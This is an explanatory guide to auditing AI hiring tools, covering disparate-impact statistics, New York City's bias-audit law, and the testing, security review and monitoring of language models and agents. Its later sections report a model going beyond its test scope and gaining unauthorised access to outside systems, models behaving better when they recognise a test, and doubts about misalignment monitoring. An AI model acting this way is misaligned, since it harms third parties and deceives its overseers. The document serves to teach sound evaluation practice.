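The impact ratio of 0.83 does not take account of luck. Even if the tool gave both groups the same chance of advancing, their rates would rarely match exactly. The auditor can use a two-proportion test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. The test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance:

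$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

$p_A$ and $p_B$ are the selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the overall rate, 850 out of 3,000 or 28.3%. The difference is 0.05 and the standard error is about 0.0175, so z is about 2.9. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. If the two groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least this large would appear about four times in a thousand.

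Version 2.1 passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test because the impact ratio measures only the size of the gap, while z also depends on the number of applicants. With a tenth as many applicants (60 of 200 advanced in group A and 25 of 100 in group B), the impact ratio would still be 0.83, but z would be only 0.9, and chance could easily explain the gap.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If the tool advanced 6 of 20 people in group A and 2 of 10 in group B, the impact ratio would be 0.67, a clear failure. But z would be only 0.6, and one more successful applicant in group B would make the rates equal. With a million applicants in each group, rates of 30% and 29.7% would give a z of 4.6, although the impact ratio would be 0.99 and few people would call the gap serious.

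An auditor should report both results, along with the number of people affected. If group B had advanced at group A's rate, 300 of its members would have reached the first page instead of 250. The auditor should also report the uncertainty in the impact ratio. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.95, so the pass on the four-fifths rule could be due to chance.

The agreed criterion was the four-fifths rule, so the auditor has to report that the tool met it, but can add that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the rejected applicant belongs to group B, her lawyer will quote the finding about chance, while the employer's lawyer will quote the finding that the tool met the four-fifths rule. Whether the employer can justify the gap as job-related is a separate legal question.

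Both tests can also mislead if the auditor sets up the comparisons badly. Counting someone who applies for ten vacancies as ten independent people exaggerates the evidence. An auditor who compares a dozen groups should expect an occasional statistically significant gap by chance, so the report should state how many comparisons the auditor made.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

None of these figures includes the 400 applicants who did not state their group. Gerchick and colleagues offer a simple way to find out how much they could matter. Let $x$ be the number of unknown applicants, $b_{app}$ the number of known applicants in group B and $b_{sel}$ the number of those whom the tool advanced. If all the unknown applicants belonged to group B, its selection rate would have to lie between these limits:

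$$\frac{b_{sel}}{b_{app}+x} \le SR_B \le \frac{b_{sel}+x}{b_{app}+x}$$

If the tool advanced none of the unknown applicants, group B's rate is at its lower limit of 250 out of 1,400, or 17.9%. If it advanced all of them, the rate is at its upper limit of 650 out of 1,400, or 46.4%. Gerchick and colleagues hold group A's rate fixed, so the auditor divides both figures by that rate, 30%. Group B's ratio could therefore range from about 0.60 to 1.55. A ratio above 1 would mean that group B had done better than group A.

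That range is too wide to be useful, but the auditor can narrow it. The ranking logs record the outcome for every applicant, including those who kept their group private. Suppose the tool advanced 100 of these 400. In the worst case for group B, all 300 unsuccessful applicants belong to it and the 100 successful ones do not. Its rate is then 250 out of 1,300, and the ratio is about 0.64. In the best case, the reverse is true, so its rate is 350 out of 1,100 and the ratio is about 1.06.

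| Assumption about the 400 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio for B | Highest ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to group B; results unknown | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| One-third belong to group B, as among known applicants; results unknown | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Any number belong to group B; 100 advanced | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| The same, but everyone else belongs to group A and changes its rate | 0.58 | 1.22 |

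The last row shows a weakness of the method. An applicant whose group is unknown and who isn't in group B may be in group A, and adding that person changes group A's rate. Gerchick and colleagues describe their bounds as demonstrative and recognise that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group.

Extreme cases are improbable, but a less extreme one could also change the finding. Among the applicants whose group is unknown, if 42 of the 300 unsuccessful ones belonged to group B and none of the successful ones did, the ratio would fall just below 0.8, so the auditor can't honestly report 0.83 as a clear pass.

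### Changing one trait at a time

Outcome tests do not show why the tool advanced fewer people from group B. A counterfactual test, which compares the tool's results for résumés that differ in one trait, can confirm or rule out some reasons. Researchers have long tested human employers in a similar way, by answering job advertisements with fictitious applications.

The third criterion in the scope statement is the vendor's claim that names do not affect the ranking. To test it, the auditor might take 500 résumés and make two copies of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. If the tool always gives the same score to the same text, a single pair with different scores would disprove the claim.

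Some tools, especially those that use language models, may score identical résumés slightly differently each time. The auditor should first submit exact copies to measure this variation. Suppose 100 of the 500 pairs get different scores, and the group A name scores higher in 65 of them. If names had no effect, the expected number would be 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so z is 3 and luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect matters too. If the name never moves anyone onto or off the first page, the vendor's claim is still false, but the score differences may have harmed nobody.

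It is hard to change only one trait between two test résumés. A name can suggest class, religion or age as well as race, so the auditor should use many names for each group. Age is even harder to isolate, because someone twenty years older usually has twenty more years of experience. If the auditor changes only the graduation year, the résumé has an odd two-decade gap.

A tool can pass a counterfactual test and still have unequal outcomes. Version 2.1 might ignore names but mark down résumés with career gaps, which are more common in group B. The auditor could test that by adding a gap to some résumés. Conversely, a tool might fail the counterfactual test but have equal overall rates, because it penalises group B's names while favouring a qualification that is more common in that group. An applicant with one of those names but without the qualification would still be penalised.

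### What New York City's audits contained

New York City has the most experience requiring such tests of employers. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests a tool's disparate impact. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. The audit must cover race, ethnicity and sex, separately and in combination, but need not cover age or disability.

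Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

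The results might have been worse with complete data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, but the researchers doubted that this would hold in practice.

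Auditors could also leave out impact ratios for groups that made up less than 2% of the data. This often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the results. The exemption has a reasonable statistical basis, since a ratio calculated from a few people is unreliable. But if every employer uses it, the audits won't show how these tools treat the smallest groups.

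Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The city allows "test data" if an employer doesn't have enough records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for fake applicants. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment however biased the tool is, because the tool didn't produce them. Other auditors used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

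Even when audits used data from real applicants, readers often couldn't tell which employer the applicants had applied to. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, even if its own applicants make up very little of the total. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in several employers' reports, all by the auditor DCI Consulting Group. The city permits pooling, so this may be lawful, but pooling makes it much harder to tell how a particular employer's cut-offs affect its applicants.

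The reports also left out basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they could not find the job it was used for. When a 2024 report followed one from 2023, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the figures reflected a new version of the tool, because the reports gave no version number. Some companies overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from the study.

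A claimant who needs to know what an employer had published when it rejected her might find only a later report about an unspecified version.

### Employers that published nothing

The published audits are a small and unusual sample. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for evidence of compliance at 391 employers in late 2023, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a hiring tool was in use. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, only 14 had posted a report. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, an early search by the trade press, found audit results for just five companies.

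The data doesn't show that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because the city covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy the same résumé ranker, and only the one that gave its output more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The public therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law, uses a tool the law doesn't cover or uses no tool at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

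The researchers contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping complies with the law and may not be a bad result for applicants, although nobody knows whether the human recruiters were any fairer.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the claimant. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover their tools.

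This may help to explain why the early results looked so favourable. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues reported that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. The two figures measure different things, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later set of reports. Neither study can show how common bias is among the tools in use, because both had to rely on what employers chose to publish.

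### Enforcement

The city did little to find the missing audits. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She said the department had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same set. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline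 never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published an audit, so the review could not have found an employer that ignored the law altogether. The 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and gains business if employers expect stricter enforcement.

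The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to use technical experts from another city agency, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's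 plans for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

It is unclear whether any of this has led to a penalty under Local Law 144. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller's findings, call such actions "rare". Employers could still face penalties, because the department now has a list of faults it missed the first time, and old reports may still be online for it to check.

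### Do these audits give false reassurance?

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for making a product look safe with an audit that could hardly have found a problem. They have found examples among audits done under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues describe one audit that used only test data and showed all its results in green on a dashboard. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

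An audit can also mislead when everything it reports is correct. An auditor might try several sets of data, or several definitions of "advanced", and publish the most flattering combination. Gerchick and colleagues point to research on this practice, which resembles how scientists sometimes rerun an analysis until it gives a significant result. The reader can't detect the problem without knowing what else the auditor tried, so the working papers should record every version of the analysis.

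The charge that audits give false comfort is too broad. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio below 0.8, which is hardly reassuring, and employers published them anyway. The false comfort often came from claims that companies and auditors made about the figures, or from news reports that employers would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. The law never required such proof, and the figures it made employers publish allowed researchers to discover how poor many of the audits were.

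Some auditors also saw benefits. One told Groves and colleagues that the work had led clients to document their AI systems and had made employees feel entitled to a say in how the company used them. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the better ones. These auditors earn their living from the audits, and some of them also thought the law seriously flawed.

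Better rules could fix many of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep old reports available. Every report would give the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period that the data covers. Auditors would have to explain how they combined data, calculate bounds to account for missing applicants and follow published guidelines before declaring that a tool had passed. These changes would be fairly cheap, and they would have prevented old reports from being overwritten and tool versions from going unidentified. A ban on invented scores would prohibit audits based on random numbers.

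Other problems are harder to fix. Applicants may have good reasons to withhold their race or sex from an employer, so some data will still be missing. Auditors will also still need vendors to cooperate, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendors were among the biggest obstacles to compliance, partly because the city places duties only on employers. Gerchick and colleagues think their recommendations would probably not be enough even if lawmakers adopted all of them.

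Better audits would not help if employers could still decide that they didn't need one. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the agency before using a covered tool. This would work only if "covered" were defined more clearly, since an employer that considers its tool outside the law would have no reason to register. A simpler rule would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight recruiters say they give it. Groves and colleagues found that industry groups had lobbied for the narrower definition, so they would probably oppose a broader one.

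Connecticut's new law on automated employment tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's, but Cunningham and Witt report that it requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Connecticut employers will have less reason to buy a meaningless audit to satisfy a regulator, but applicants will have no published figures to examine, and most will see an employer's test results only if they sue.

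## Testing behaviour and security

A résumé ranker that advanced applicants at random would treat every group about equally but would be useless. An auditor may therefore also need to test whether a system does what its vendor claims and whether outsiders could make it behave in unintended ways. The scope statement for version 2.1 contained only one claim about how the tool works, that names do not affect the ranking, and excluded information security, so the employer would have to commission most of the tests below separately.

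### Accuracy and calibration

Suppose the vendor also claims that version 2.1 reads job titles and dates correctly in 97% of résumés. The auditor takes 1,000 résumés, has two people write down the correct titles and dates, and compares their answers with the tool's. The tool gets 970 right, so the claim is true. But it read 891 of the 900 typed files correctly (99%) and only 79 of the 100 photographs of paper résumés (79%). People without a computer are probably more likely to send a photograph, so the errors may affect some groups more than others.

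The auditor should report accuracy for each condition and each group, with the number of cases behind each figure. A test on only 100 photographs, for example, might leave a plausible range of 70% to 86% for the tool's true accuracy. The auditor should also count each kind of error separately, because a diagnostic tool's missed tumours and false alarms have very different consequences for patients.

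Some tools attach a probability to each result. A tool is well calibrated if outcomes it rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a hiring tool predicts whether applicants would stay for a year, and the auditor finds 1,000 past hires it rated as 80% likely to stay. If 800 stayed, the tool is well calibrated overall. But if those 800 include 510 of the 600 hires in group A (85%) and 290 of the 400 in group B (72.5%), its predictions were too low for group A and too high for group B.

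A perfectly calibrated tool can still be useless for choosing between people, for example if it gives all 1,000 of them the same 80% chance. The auditor also can't check the predictions for applicants the employer rejected, since nobody knows how long they would have stayed.

### Changed inputs, repeated runs and unintended uses

To test robustness, the auditor changes the input and checks that the output changes when it should, and only then. An applicant's rank should stay the same if she uses a different font or lists her education before her jobs. It should fall if the auditor deletes a licence that the job requires. The auditor needs both kinds of change because a tool that gave every résumé the same score would pass the font test. One useful measure is the share of applicants whom an irrelevant change moves onto or off the first page of results.

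The auditor can also measure consistency using the exact copies submitted before a name test. If the same application reaches the first page in seven runs out of ten, the applicant's chances depend partly on luck, however accurate the tool is on average. Inconsistency matters more when a task has many steps. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time.

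The auditor should also test uses that the vendor did not intend but that customers could easily try by accident. For a résumé ranker, these include ranking applicants for a job it wasn't designed for, processing a résumé in a language it doesn't support and scoring a file that contains no résumé. Ideally the tool returns a warning instead of a score. If it gives a blank page a middling score, recruiters are unlikely to notice it among hundreds of others. The vendor's support requests are a good source of examples that customers have actually tried.

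### What differs for language models

A language model produces text, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding which answers are acceptable. Human graders are slow, so many testers use a second language model to grade the answers. In that case, people should also grade a sample, and the auditor should report how often the human and automatic grades agree, because a lenient grader makes any model look better than it is. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer, so the auditor should ask each question in several ways.

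Official guidance on AI testing is new. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. It covers choosing the objective and benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST then took comments until October 6 on another draft testing framework, AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026). An auditor can follow these drafts and say so, but shouldn't describe them as settled standards.

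A model that saw the test questions during training may score well only because it memorised the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that avoids this problem by using test data that models have not seen. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text. An auditor of a commercial product can do the same on a small scale by writing new cases and keeping them from the vendor.

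NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Executive Gov reports that the two can differ and need different calculations. An employer cares about generalized accuracy because its applicants will differ from the auditor's test cases. NIST's researchers estimated generalized accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question. They tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

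Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

### What differs for agents

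An agent takes actions, such as sending emails or changing files. Suppose the vendor also sells an assistant that answers applicants' questions and books their interviews. An auditor who checks only whether the assistant booked the right interview could miss that it also opened another applicant's file. The auditor needs to examine every action and look for changes the task didn't require.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance on automated testing in July 2026. The guidance excludes tests of agents because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolding and sandboxes, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to them. Scaffolding is the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. A model can behave differently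 with different scaffolding, so the auditor should test the two together. When the network met in Seoul that July, members were still raising open questions about testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

One test run isn't enough to show how a model behaves. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would have missed the problem about four times in five, and one who ran it ten times would still have missed it about one time in ten.

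The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in four other incidents, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, where it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An auditor should therefore check the sandbox before the first run. The record should also include the exact instructions and permissions, so that readers can tell whether the testers had sanctioned an action.

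### What a clean result allows

Suppose the auditor gives the interview assistant 300 independent tasks and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

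So the test is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this rate.

| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The auditor has shown that a failure rate above 1% would probably have produced at least one failure, not that the assistant fails 1% of the time. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the failure. An employer might tolerate 10,000 clumsy emails but not 10,000 that reveal an applicant's disability to a stranger.

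The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the auditor notices every failure. If the auditor wrote 30 tasks and ran each ten times, and the assistant's success depends mostly on the task, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than 300, and the upper limit is closer to 9.5%. If the trials are independent but the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles from about 1% to about 2%.

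Searches for failures can miss cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

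The assumption most likely to fail is that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose all 300 tasks were in English, but a tenth of the employer's applicants write in Spanish. The test provides no direct evidence about that tenth. If $w$ is the share of real use that the auditor left out, the worst case is that the assistant fails on all of it:

$$p_{\text{use}} \le 0.01(1-w) + w$$

With $w$ at 0.1, the limit is 10.9%, or 109,000 failures in a million uses. The assumption behind this limit is extreme, but more English tasks can't rule it out. Even after a million English trials without a failure, the limit would be slightly above 10%. A few dozen tasks in Spanish would be far more useful. The same problem arises if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even if the cases look realistic to the auditor.

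### What security testers examine

The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of security, because an attacker chooses the inputs most likely to work and can keep trying. A fault that appears once in 10,000 normal uses may appear every time for someone who knows how to cause it. Security testers therefore search for weaknesses instead of sampling typical cases. Their report should state what they examined, how long they tested and what access they had.

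OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, keeps a list of the ten main risks for applications that use large language models. The 2025 edition includes manipulated inputs, leaks of sensitive information, weak supply chains and "excessive agency", meaning a system can do more than it should. OWASP has published a separate list for agents. An auditor can use the lists to check that an audit's scope doesn't omit a familiar risk. A vendor's statement that it "follows OWASP" is much less useful unless the vendor also says who tested each item and how.

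| Area | What the auditor examines | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Who can read applications, change settings or replace the model | A recruiter who left in March can still change the cut-off score |
| Data leakage | Whether answers, error messages or stored files expose information to the wrong person | The assistant tells one applicant about another's interview |
| Manipulated inputs | Whether content from outside can override the system's instructions | The assistant obeys an instruction in an applicant's document |
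| Supply chain | The origin, version and known flaws of outside models, data and software | The vendor can't say which version of an outside model it uses |
| Agent permissions | What the agent can read, change or send, and which actions need a person's approval | The assistant can delete applications, though it only needs to book interviews |

Manipulated inputs are especially difficult to guard against because a language model receives both its instructions and the applicant's document as text, and may not keep the two apart. NIST cautions in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the known defences have limits. The auditor should test the vendor's filters and ask what would happen if they failed.

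What an assistant can be made to do depends largely on its permissions. OWASP traces excessive agency to too many functions, overly broad permissions, or too much freedom to act without approval. The auditor can list everything the assistant can do and ask the vendor why it needs each ability. If the assistant cannot send attachments, no input can make it email somebody's résumé as one. That conclusion is stronger than one drawn from 300 clean trials, provided ordinary software enforces the limit. An instruction telling the model not to send attachments is much weaker, because the model might not follow it.

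The auditor also needs to confirm that safeguards work in the live product and worked throughout the period under review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the report, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap it had missed for eleven months in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. The company then retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. A policy document describing the filters would have been little help in finding the gap.

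Auditors usually give a vendor time to fix a serious weakness before they publish it. They should record when they told the vendor and when the vendor fixed it, since both dates may matter if someone exploits the weakness in between.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

A claim that a system will not do something terrible is much harder to test. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Its previous rating was "very low". The argument rested on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

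METR published its opinion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

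These views are consistent. A surveyor might believe a house is safe because it has only one storey, yet find that the owner never properly inspected the foundations. That opinion wouldn't justify adding three more storeys. Similarly, METR's agreement applies to the models the report covered and provides little reassurance about more capable ones. Anthropic can accurately say that METR agreed with its rating, but not that METR confirmed its models were aligned.

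The doubt about methods also affects how much weight to give Anthropic's own results. Suppose, using invented figures, that its tests would look reassuring 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result would then multiply the odds of low risk by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the risk was low would raise that estimate to about 54%.

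Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They assessed the company's argument but did not repeat its tests, so their opinion gives only limited assurance. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and METR made only small changes after receiving Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion.

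METR had much more access for a review of another section of the same report, on the danger of models automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR had found that the February version of the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises both parts of the October opinion in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

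Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" such risks. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could prove false. Cotra also points out that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. Her objection is strong for catastrophic risk but much weaker for a claim that a tool reads dates correctly, which two people can check against a set of résumés.

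### What a test record must contain

Another tester should be able to repeat the work from the record alone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out the elements that a test method may include, which can help an auditor spot omissions. For the 300 trials of the interview assistant, the record needs at least the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact version of the assistant, its scaffolding and the model underneath, with the date of each run |
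| Settings | Instructions to the model, randomness settings, tools, permissions, internet access, and which safeguards were on |
| Prompts or cases | The full text of every task, how the auditor chose it and how many times the assistant attempted it |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a failure, when the auditor fixed that rule, who or what did the grading, and how often graders disagreed |
| Failures | Every failure, with the complete output and actions, including any that the auditor later blamed on the test itself |
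| Exclusions | Every run left out, who decided to exclude it, when and why |

Excluding trials can change the result substantially. Suppose the auditor ran 305 trials but dropped five because the booking system crashed. If the assistant caused the crashes, those trials were failures, so the observed rate is 1.6% instead of zero, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Dropping them may have been reasonable, but a second tester can judge that only if the record mentions the excluded trials.

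Repeating a test on a language model rarely produces the same words, so a second tester should compare failure rates. If the first auditor found no failures in 300 trials and the second found three in another 300, the difference would not show that the first auditor was careless. If the underlying failure rate were the same in both sets, three failures in total would all fall in the second set about one time in eight.

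The auditor can keep secret test cases in a sealed file and show them to a later reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor should agree to keep a working copy of the version the auditor tested. If the vendor deletes that version after an update, nobody can rerun the test, although someone with the original outputs could still check the grading.

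## Monitoring a system in use and acting on findings

The audit of version 2.1 lapsed in June, when the vendor shipped version 2.2. A ranking tool combines many details of a résumé into one score, and retraining the tool can change how much any of those details counts. Most scores may barely move, but applicants near the bottom of the first page have very similar scores, so a slight change can push some of them off it.

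Results can also change even if the vendor doesn't change the tool. For example, the employer might advertise on a new site and attract different applicants. Some systems also keep learning after release. *Recital 155* in the preamble to the EU AI Act mentions the risks from such systems as a reason for vendors to monitor them.

### What to measure

No single figure covers everything that can go wrong with a résumé ranker, so the employer might check five each month.

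| Measure | Monthly check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Compare this month's résumés with those in the audit | The résumés can change without harming anyone |
| Error rate | Two people check the job titles and dates that the tool read in 100 résumés | A small sample misses rare errors |
| Group outcomes | Calculate selection rates and impact ratios | One month may contain few applicants, and some won't state their group |
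| Overrides | Count how often recruiters skip someone on the first page or contact someone from a later one | A low count may mean that recruiters agree with the tool or that they have stopped thinking about it |
| Complaints | Log each one with its date and the tool's version | Most rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them |

Input drift is a change in the data that a system receives. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether their borrowers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The analyst sorts the inputs into $k$ categories and compares the share in each category at the time of the audit, $p_i$, with the share now, $q_i$:

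$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If nothing has changed, the index is zero. By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large change.

Suppose 10% of résumés were photographs at the time of the audit and 90% were typed files. In July, photographs make up 20%. The index is (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.08, which counts as a small change. But version 2.1 misread 21% of photographs and only 1% of typed files. If version 2.2 is no better, its overall error rate will have risen from 3% to 5%, with most of the extra errors falling on people who have no computer. If half the applicants instead switched from one typed format to another that the tool reads equally well, the index would be large but nobody would be worse off.

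The index is still useful because the employer can calculate it on the day the résumés arrive, without knowing anyone's race or waiting to see who gets hired. The employer can use it to decide where to look for a possible fault, then check the error rates and group outcomes to see whether the fault exists.

### Version 2.2 in July

July is a quiet month for hiring, and only 300 applicants state their group.

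| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 100 | 19 | 19% | 0.19 ÷ 0.30 = 0.63 |

The ratio is well below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. The two-proportion test that the auditor used in the spring now gives a z of 2.04, just past the usual limit of 1.96. If the two groups had equal chances, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of months.

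This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result would not have been significant if one more person from group B had reached the first page (z would have been 1.85). It is also unclear whether the update made anything worse. Group B's selection rate fell from 25% under version 2.1 to 19% under version 2.2, but a drop that size among only 100 people could easily be chance (z is about 1.3). The employer has a good reason to investigate version 2.2 but can't yet conclude that it caused the drop.

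### False alarms and missed faults

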